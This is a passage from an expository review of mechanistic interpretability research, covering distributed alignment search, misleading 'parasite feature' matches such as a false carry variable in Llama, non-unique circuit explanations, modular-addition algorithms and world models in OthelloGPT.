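Rᵀh_o lists the strength of the original activation along each of the k directions, and Rᵀh_c lists the same for the counterfactual activation. The formula replaces the first list with the second and leaves everything perpendicular to the k directions unchanged. In the tiny network, R is the single column [0.94, 0.34].

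Training adjusts R to minimise

Loss(R) = −Σ log p(y* | b, s, R)

where y* is the answer that the task model gives after the swap and p is the probability that the patched network assigns to that answer. For the addition swap above, y* is 14. The network's weights stay fixed, as does the task model (researchers can also do the reverse and train a network to match a causal model). In the original version of DAS, the researcher chooses the layer and the number of directions, and usually tries several of each.

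Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on an equality task from psychology. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are both true. Their small network solved the task perfectly. For the task model that compares each pair and then compares the results, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These scores were measured on the same swaps used to train R, which inflates the DAS score, but rival task models did not get a similar boost. One whose inner variable is the identity of the first object stayed near 50%.

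On the second task, BERT had to judge whether changing one word preserves the truth of a sentence, as when "taxi" becomes "car". A "not" reverses the direction of the inference. DAS again reached an IIA of 100%, this time for a task model with one variable for the negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. But when Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched inside the directions for the second variable, they found parts that encoded the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. So BERT seems to have stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same kind of search in the equality network gave scores close to chance, which suggests that this network did store the relation itself.

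### A language model checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS so that training also chooses the number of directions. They applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model with seven billion weights. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked Alpaca to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four task models, all of which solve the task perfectly.

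| Inner variables of the task model | Best IIA | IIA with a random R |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | About 50% |
| The mid-point of the range | 70% | About 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | About 60% |

The top two models are compatible, since the first describes the same procedure as the second in less detail. Both did far better than the alternatives, so Alpaca apparently compared the amount with each limit separately.

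Wu and colleagues then kept R fixed and changed the prompts. An R trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 95% on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 83% both when they inserted irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. These transfer tests are stronger evidence than the original scores, because the same search on an untrained network of the same design reached up to 69% at first but 0% on the transfer tests.

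A negative result is harder to interpret. Even if the right task model is among the candidates, DAS could miss a variable that the network encodes in a strongly non-linear way.

### What a partial match means

Pîslar and colleagues used DAS on the version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers, x, y and z. Up to layer 4 they could locate each number separately, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11 they could locate only the total. In the layers between, x + y scored higher than y + z or x + z, as GPT-2's left-to-right attention would suggest, but none of the three subtotals matched perfectly, so the network does not seem to add the numbers in cleanly separate steps.

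If 70% of swaps succeed, the task model could be mostly right, or it could be a misleading account that happens to fit many cases. Pîslar and colleagues address this by using different task models for different inputs and assigning any inputs left over to a trivial model that makes no claim about the intermediate steps. When they tested GPT-2 small on a set of 64 logical expressions, one combined model covered 75% of the inputs with no failed swaps, while its component models covered at most half each. Accepting some failed swaps increases the coverage, so a researcher has to choose between a claim about more inputs and a more accurate one.

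Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the failures to improve the task model. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its mistakes do not count against the task model, and use DAS or a similar method to find a candidate alignment. They then build a graph whose points are inputs, connecting two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. An algorithm looks for groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist, and a classifier learns to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

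Li and colleagues' clearest success was on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are simple comparisons between symbols. The formula "(a or c) and (b or c)" always gives the same answers, so it is a rival task model. They deliberately started with a task model whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a place in layer 7 where this model had an IIA of about 78%.

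The graph separated inputs for which "a and b" is false from those for which it is true. Swaps worked within each group and often failed between the two, as expected if the place holds c. When "a and b" is false, the answer is c, so copying c copies the answer, but when "a and b" is true, the answer is true whatever c is. If a, b and c are independent and each is true half the time, a place that held only c would score 13/16, or 81%, which is close to the observed figure.

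Li and colleagues therefore added "a and b" to the task model as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure on this variable separated out a, and the finished model was "(a and b) or c" rather than the equivalent formula. This model accounted for the whole computation, up from a 78% match. But the researchers already knew that a, b and c were the natural terms for describing the buckets. On a less familiar task, someone would first have to work out what the inputs in a bucket have in common.

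The method also helped with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The prompts listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs of prompts were interchangeable. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last, but failed for those in the middle. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by checking each position by hand. Li and colleagues add a way to predict whether the explanation applies to a new prompt. A simple rule about position selected prompts with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used SAE features raised this to 98%.

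A high score inside a bucket can mean much less than this. Li and colleagues tested a set of directions in Llama-3.1-8B that were supposed to encode the language people speak in a given city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so directions with no effect would pass that test. Only swaps between cities with different languages could have supported the hypothesis, and these mostly failed.

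## When does a good match prove nothing?

Better-chosen swaps exposed the weak match on cities and languages. But a task model can pass every possible swap even when the network does not follow it. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, and they disagree about how much each one matters.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the field's own tests pick out a single explanation. They trained a small network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search completely. They counted 56 formulas, up to three levels deep, that build XOR from simpler logic gates. For example, a network could compute "a or b" and "a and b", then check that only the first is true. It could also compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", then check whether either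 is true.

For the where-then-what strategy, they ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, requiring the labels to stay consistent from layer to layer. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 labellings that worked. For the what-then-where strategy, they took only two of the 56 formulas and searched for neurons that could correspond to each gate. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA across the two formulas, and each formula had at least one. Together, the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, and most of them differ on the algorithm or its location.

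XOR has only four distinct inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues made the task more demanding by training the same network on up to four logic gates at once. But when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the small final part alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so the number of competing explanations there is unknown.

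One reply is that an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it can be useful even if others do the same. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This position is reasonable for someone who only wants predictions on familiar inputs, but less so for a developer who wants to remove an ability, because explanations that place the same step in different neurons imply different edits. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

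### A map that does the work itself

Causal abstraction doesn't require the straight directions that DAS looks for, and some features seem to be encoded non-linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function φ. The researcher applies φ to the original activation h_o and the counterfactual activation h_c, replaces the numbers that stand for the chosen variable in φ(h_o) with those from φ(h_c), and applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation.

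The paper proves that for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, some φ makes the match perfect:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give each variable in the algorithm one of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
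- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, the paper proves that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly satisfies the assumption about different activations.

The swap from the three-number task shows why the theorem holds. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source is 4, 5, 6. Each produces an activation that no other input produces, so φ can turn each activation into a list in which any one number identifies the input. After the swap, one number in the list identifies 4, 5, 6 and the rest identify 1, 3, 5. No ordinary input gives this mixture, so whoever designs φ can choose which activation φ⁻¹ assigns to it. To make the network match (x + y) + z, they choose an activation from which the remaining layers output 14. To make it match x + (y + z), they choose one that leads to 12. There are always enough activations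 to choose from, because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many activations that lead to any given answer.

A map like this is a lookup table that contains the right result for every swap, so the network only has to turn that result into an output. The perfect IIA is therefore almost no evidence of how the network computes its answers.

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training. To test whether training can find one, the researchers used small reversible neural networks as maps. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom went home. Tom gave the book to", where the answer is "Ann". The task model had one inner variable, which recorded whether the second sentence began with the first or second name. The language models tested came from Pythia, an open family, and had between 31 million and 410 million weights. IIA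 reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. These models do not solve the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

Flexible maps also removed a difference between layers seen in the original DAS experiments. On the equality task with four objects, linear maps matched the task model well in the early layers and much less well in the third. Flexible maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, and the match exceeded 80% in an untrained network.

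### Simpler maps and unfamiliar inputs

An obvious response is to limit how complicated φ may be, and the Pythia results give some support for this. For the largest model, a map with eight layers worked almost perfectly at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. The simplicity of the map needed for a good match therefore seems to reflect what the network has learned, even though the existence of a map shows little.

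It is hard to decide how complex a map to allow. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in another form. If they allow more complex maps, they may be measuring the map rather than the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named after this choice. Its experiments make linear maps look like the natural limit, because their IIA rises with the model's own accuracy, but the researchers say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, since a complicated probe may memorise the labels, and they never agreed on how complicated a probe should be.

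Testing on unfamiliar inputs is a more direct check for a lookup table. The flexible maps passed ordinary tests on new sentences, but their test IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different sets of names. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on other data.

New inputs can also eliminate some rival explanations. Suppose a network copies its first input and ignores its second, but the two are equal in every test. Someone could wrongly conclude that it copies the second, and only a test in which the inputs differ would correct the mistake. New inputs don't help with the XOR network, because the tests already covered all four combinations of inputs.

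### The argument over linear illusions

DAS can also produce a misleading match, even though its map is less flexible than the one the theorem's construction needs. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues recount in *Parasite Features* (2026), Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described an "interpretability illusion" of this kind by 2024. It depends on two perpendicular directions. Activations vary between inputs along the first, but this variation has no effect on the output. Movement along the second would affect the output, but activations do not normally vary along it, so it is called dormant. If DAS finds a diagonal between the two, a swap turns a difference along the first direction into movement along the second. The output then changes as the task model predicts, but through a route that the network does not normally use.

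Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a network's real representation of a variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that changes those directions is not necessarily misleading. According to Méloux and colleagues, they also argued that DAS explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Geiger co-authored both this reply and the paper that introduced DAS. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side states what it wants to use an explanation for. But the problem remains for anyone who wants to know how the network normally reaches its answers.

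### Gender and verbs

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader kind of illusion that can occur without an ineffective or dormant direction. They start with a task model that is obviously wrong for English, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this model, "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

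Take a language model that handles English verbs correctly. In one layer, let the strength along some direction be −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, and let later layers use it to choose the verb. Now add a neuron to that layer which is −2 for masculine subjects and +2 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does. If we write the gender neuron first and the number direction second, the two subjects are

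man = [−2, −1]

woman = [2, −1]

Suppose DAS picks the direction halfway between them, [0.71, 0.71]. A swap along this diagonal, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, gives [0, 1]. The number direction now has the value for a plural subject, so the network continues with "are". In the opposite swap, "woman" becomes [0, −3] and the verb stays singular. Both results agree with the false task model, although the network never uses the gender neuron.

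Real models don't contain a neuron that someone added for the purpose, but they often have directions that separate inputs by gender. Sutter and colleagues define the two ingredients as follows:

- A discriminative direction u separates inputs by some property. For an activation a, u · a is greater than d if the input has the property and less than −d if it does not.
- A steering direction v controls some aspect of the output. If v · a is greater than t, the network gives one kind of answer, and if it is less than −t, the network gives the other.

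A parasite feature is an apparent variable created by an alignment map. The map uses differences along one direction, u, to change activations along another direction, v, even though the network processes the two independently.

DAS swaps a value along a single direction, so it can only turn a large difference in gender into a large enough push. If the extra neuron were −1 and +1 instead, the same swap would move the number direction from −1 to 0, which may not change the verb. A general linear map can amplify the push. When u and v are perpendicular, there is a map for which the swap becomes

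h = h_o + [u · (h_c − h_o)](u + λv)

With λ = 1, the smaller gender difference is enough, and "man" moves from [−1, −1] to [1, 1]. For the trick to work on every pair of inputs, λ has to satisfy

(m + t) / 2d < λ < g / s

Here m is the greatest strength of any activation along v, g is the smallest distance between any activation and the steering threshold, and s is the largest difference along u between two inputs of the same class. Inputs from different classes differ by more than 2d along u, so the lower limit ensures that a swap between them crosses the threshold. The upper limit prevents a swap within a class from crossing the threshold. Both limits can be met when the inputs form two tight, well-separated clusters along u, which is common for features that a network encodes clearly. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for the rotations used in DAS, under stricter conditions.

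### A false carry in addition

To look for parasite features in real models, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than DAS. It rotates the whole activation, then applies a linear transformation to just two of the results. They trained it to link gender to verb number, and it succeeded in the language model Pythia-1B. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, it raised the odds of the targeted verb form about 17-fold on average, compared with about 8-fold for the plain rotation used in DAS. In GPT-2 Medium, both raised the odds about 12-fold, so ordinary DAS may also find parasite features.

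This result is unlikely to mislead anyone. The models continue "The woman next to the counter" with a singular verb, so the task model fails before anyone performs a swap. Addition is more worrying because the candidate task model is plausible and always gives the right answer.

In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so a person carries 1 to the tens. A network might have a variable for whether there is a carry. If it does, copying that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of such sums correctly, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had included the carry as a candidate variable. Rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded, with its best results in layer 20, and it also worked on sums that were not in its training data. By the usual standard, this would count as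 discovering a carry variable.

Sutter and colleagues then used the same method to train maps in which a carry changed the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of the correct 10. Every map worked on at least 96.6% of swaps. The maps could evidently link the difference between carrying and not carrying to almost any change in the answer, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama itself links a carry to a change of 10.

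Neither restricting the map nor testing it on unfamiliar inputs solves this problem. The map was linear, and a parasite feature can carry over to new inputs because both of its directions do. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues linked the topic of a review to its verdict, so that swapping the topic between food and entertainment changed whether Llama judged the review to be positive. They trained the map on one set of nouns and adjectives, and when they tested it on another, the odds of the targeted verdict still rose 37-fold on average.

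### Checking the connection

Checking for parasite features requires testing whether the network itself connects the two directions. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had selected and recorded how the output changed. For addition, sums with and without a carry were far apart along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other, so moving an activation from the "carry" side to the "no carry" side had little effect by itself. They ran the same test on a real dependency, between the grammatical number of the subject and that of the verb, and found that singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones.

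They also removed the plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy on two-digit sums went from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after they removed random planes. If the plane held a carry variable that Llama depended on, accuracy should have fallen much further. But networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so Sutter and colleagues treat this as strong evidence rather than proof. The tests also don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it could store one non-linearly.

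These checks answer the objection about linear illusions better than a higher IIA could, but they depend on judging what counts as independent. Sutter and colleagues do not have a full definition of independence, but they offer two conditions, either of which should usually be sufficient: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or moving along the discriminative direction does not affect where the steering direction changes the output. Gender and verb number are easy to classify as unrelated in English. In a task that people understand less well, they may not know which connections to suspect.

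### Which differences matter?

Checking for parasites would not reduce the XOR network's 45,000 explanations to one. But some differences between the explanations may be harmless, and researchers use identifiability theory to try to work out which. The theory concerns how far the data and a set of assumptions determine what a model learns. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) applies it to concepts that are each represented by a block of several numbers. Two networks may use the same blocks but arrange the information inside them differently.

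They prove that such differences do not affect the causal meaning of a block. Any reversible change within blocks preserves that meaning, as does any reordering of the numbers, as long as the researcher updates the record of which numbers belong to which concept and always intervenes on whole blocks. Any other reversible change breaks at least one possible match between blocks and concepts. For example, let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1 and represent separate concepts, and replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂. Reading the first concept now requires both y₁ and x₂, and setting x₁ to 0 means copying x₂ into y₁ instead of setting a number to a fixed value.

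Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and rebuild it. They trained a reference network and ten others, and kept the four of those ten that rebuilt their inputs accurately enough. When they edited a concept's block in the reference network and translated the edit into the codes of the other four, it had nearly the intended effect. This shows that some explanations that look different are the same one in different coordinates. But the theorem takes the blocks and a correct task model as given, so it can't be used to choose between two XOR formulas or to detect a parasite feature.

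Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing an explanation at all. They ask whether two networks share one, whatever it is. Their method creates variants of each network by altering components that do not matter for the task. It then checks whether two variants of the same network resemble each other more than they resemble a variant of the other network, where resemblance means that a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once from each side and adds a point whenever the answer is yes. If s is the total number of points, the score is

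congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks work in the same way, variants should resemble their own network more closely in about half of cases, so s/n and congruity should both be about 1. If variants always resemble their own network more closely, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers to implement each program. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. Congruity was high between transformers that implemented the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Ann and Tom, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with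 the differences earlier researchers had found in their circuits.

The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. It also partly addresses non-uniqueness, because people who prefer different explanations can still agree on whether two networks work alike. But to make variants of a trained language model, researchers must first decide which components matter, and even the tiny XOR network had 85 circuits to choose from.

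## Does a structured representation mean a structured computation?

The false carry that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama was a clear structure in the activations that the model did not seem to use for adding. Language models also contain more striking structures, such as the circle of months, and networks trained on lists of Othello moves encode the board. These structures suggest, but do not establish, that the networks calculate by moving around the circle or by applying the rules of the game to the board. Researchers have been able to check how the network calculates for a few tasks.

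### Adding by rotation

In modular addition, the count starts again from 0 once it reaches a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on such sums and recovered the whole algorithm from the weights and activations. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, the network had a single layer and p was 113.

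The network turns each number into an angle. A number a becomes the point (cos ωa, sin ωa) on a circle, where ω = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p wrap around. To add b, the network rotates the point further, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb

It then scores every possible answer c by rotating back by c:

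cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) sin ωc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b, ignoring multiples of p.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 sits at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 sits at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0). The identities give

cos: (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin: (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

which is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

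With p = 113 and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer itself. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from several values of k. For example, an answer that is off by one scores −0.61 at k = 40. Researchers call these sines and cosines Fourier features. The period of a feature is the distance between two numbers that it places at the same point.

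Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by removing chosen frequencies from the network and observing the effect, so in this case a circular representation did go with a circular computation. They also found that during training the network first memorised its examples, then gradually built up the rotation mechanism, and finally removed what it had memorised. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only in the last phase, long after the mechanism had begun to form.

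### The same circles, added differently

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that a network could start from the same circles and still use another algorithm. They called the rotation method the Clock and its rival the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network simply adds the two points:

(cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb)

For 8 and 6 this gives (−1.5, −0.87), which points to 7 o'clock, halfway between the two numbers. The direction is always half the angle of the sum, so later layers have to double it. They must also give the same answer for opposite directions. For example, 2 + 0 points to 1 o'clock, directly opposite 7, and the answer to both sums is 2.

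Researchers can tell the two methods apart by the length of the combined vector. In the Pizza, the length depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is 1.73 for 8 and 6, but 0 for 8 and 2, whose points cancel. In the Clock, the length is always 1. A probe that found the circles in the encodings of a and b could not distinguish the methods, because both begin with those circles. Zhong and colleagues reported Clocks in transformers with ordinary attention and Pizzas in transformers whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight.

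Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They studied 703 trained networks, with p = 59, and found that neurons in the first layer closely follow the formula

cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. They prove that if φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron with the same frequency, the neurons together encode the flat disc of points that the Pizza predicts. If the two shifts are independent, the neurons encode a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the Clock. In practice, the supposed Clock and Pizza networks were almost indistinguishable. Even in the original networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons, as expected for a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible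 in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes the common method as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons favours answers at nearly regular intervals. For one group with frequency 15, the interval is 59/15, or about 3.9. Several groups with different intervals overlap on only one answer.

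This is good evidence that the two designs produce the same representations. It is less certain that they also run the same algorithm, because that claim depends mainly on the shape of the activations in successive layers, and the dispute began with two algorithms whose activations have the same shape.

A computation can also be orderly when the representation looks disordered. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, and researchers took this as a sign of a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks use only a few frequencies when the numbers are arranged by their exponents as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents.

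### Six months after August

These networks learned only modular arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied a general language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The circle of months suggests that the model rotates August by six twelfths of a turn to reach February. It could instead treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and then convert 14 to February.

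The model's mistakes favour the second account. When the offset was at most one full cycle, Llama answered 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours on a 24-hour clock. With offsets of up to two years, it answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when the count went past December. A circle has no beginning or end, so if the model were using rotation, going past December should be no harder.

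To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues applied DAS to the last token of the prompt and searched separately for the starting month, the offset and the answer. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps had an IIA on new pairs of 93.4% for the starting month and 97.5% for the offset. Just after it, the score for the starting month had dropped by about 80 points, and the answer could now be swapped with an IIA of 85.2%. This MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs, and to do the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=".

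There was no usable circle of months at that point. Probes detected a circle at the input month's token, but could not reliably detect one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

The most informative experiments moved activations between tasks. If the model stores an ordinary sum in layer 18, copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into any question about months should make the model answer "February". This produced the expected answer about as often as the model correctly answers comparable month questions without intervention. The success rate was at least 40% for all three cyclic tasks.

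Feucht and colleagues also copied in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, where the model should answer 14. The model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting those in which it gave 114 instead of 14, and it never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, yet they produced different numbers in the addition prompt. Rotation around a circle of 12 cannot explain that, because 3 and 15 are the same point on the circle.

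The swaps also explain many of the wrong answers. For example, Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the correct sum is 30. Copying the activation from a failed prompt into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

A misleading match like the false carry is less plausible here. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on only one task, so nothing in the training rewarded producing the number 14 in response to a question about months.

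### Twenty-eight neurons

Llama does use circles to add, but their periods suit base-10 arithmetic rather than the 12-month calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to predict sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T), where n is the sum and T is the period. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For n = 14, the period-2 feature shows that the sum is even, the period-5 feature shows that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and the period-10 feature gives the last digit. Longer periods help to separate 14 from 4 and 24. The same circles appeared when the researchers applied these probes to months, weekdays and hours, although the natural periods for those are 12, 7 and 24.

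To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed them while it answered questions about dates and times. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July, so setting the features to their values for 6 should produce June. Averaged over many prompts, such edits moved the model towards the chosen answer, but they had to make the features ten times stronger than usual. On some prompts, such as "three months after January", the edits mostly failed. The features therefore influence the answer but don't fully determine it.

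Feucht and colleagues next studied the neurons that write the sum. In layer 18, 28 of the MLP's neurons (about 0.2%) have outputs that lie largely within the subspace for the sum. All but one of the neurons that the same criterion picked out for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28. The researchers first switched off the 28 neurons, then left them on and switched off all the others in that MLP.

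| Task | Normal accuracy | The 28 switched off | Only the 28 left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

The neurons form groups, each handling one period. For "four hours after 18:00", where the sum is 22, the outputs of the period-5 group add up to a vector pointing at 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one set of weights responds mainly to the starting time and another to the offset, and the neuron multiplies the results. The trigonometric identities require products of this kind. Two neurons handle the sum's parity (whether it is odd or even). Switching off only those two moved probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

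Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February, and they chose the cut-off for the 28 neurons by eye. Their account also fits weekdays less well. Weekdays copied into addition prompts gave sums four higher than expected if Monday is 1, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers do not claim to know how the model numbers the days. They tested only one model, and only questions that count forwards. But the evidence against rotation by twelfths is strong for the step they studied, and nobody could have obtained it by looking only at the circle of months.

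### A board inside a move predictor

The candidate algorithms for arithmetic are short enough to write down. Many researchers hope that networks learn something larger, a world model, which represents the state and rules of the process that generated their data. The standard test case is Othello, in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's tiles that it traps in a line. OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board or the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that over 99% of its moves are legal.

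According to the same paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2023 that probes could recover the board state from OthelloGPT's activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes were enough, and that editing activations along the probes' directions changed the model's moves. Other researchers found a linear encoding of the board in a transformer with just one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and considerable similarity between the models. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the original experiments.

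"OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" (2024) examined how the model works out the state of the board and concluded that it uses many local rules rather than one general procedure. A person who knows Othello applies the same flipping rule everywhere. A local rule might instead be that the tile on one particular square has probably changed colour if someone has just played on a certain square nearby.

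Both findings can be true, because a large enough collection of local rules could track the board accurately. The edits show that later layers use the board representation, but not that earlier layers computed it systematically. The difference matters for unusual positions, which a general rule would handle but a collection of local rules might not cover.

### What counts as a world model?

Part of the argument is about words. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that researchers can test. Let w be the state of the world, x = α(w) the data that the network receives, z = f₁(x) its activations and y = f₂(z) its output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear one, recovers a simplified description φ of the world:

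g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

On its own, this condition is too easy to meet, so they add others:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers the description directly from the input x.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function recovers it from the output y.
- It is *causal* if the description in z determines some varying aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines all of it.
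- It is *local* if the conditions hold only for some inputs.

The first of these conditions can exclude even a map of geography found inside a language model. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map, so finding one in the model does not prove that the model worked it out. The condition on outputs excludes a network that encodes mood because developers trained it to label the mood of a text. For causality, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network that predicts the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found one neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment, and fixing its value at 0 or 1 made the generated text negative or positive. The neuron is causal but not complete, since sentiment alone does not determine the next character. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that the networks for modular addition may contain a complete model.

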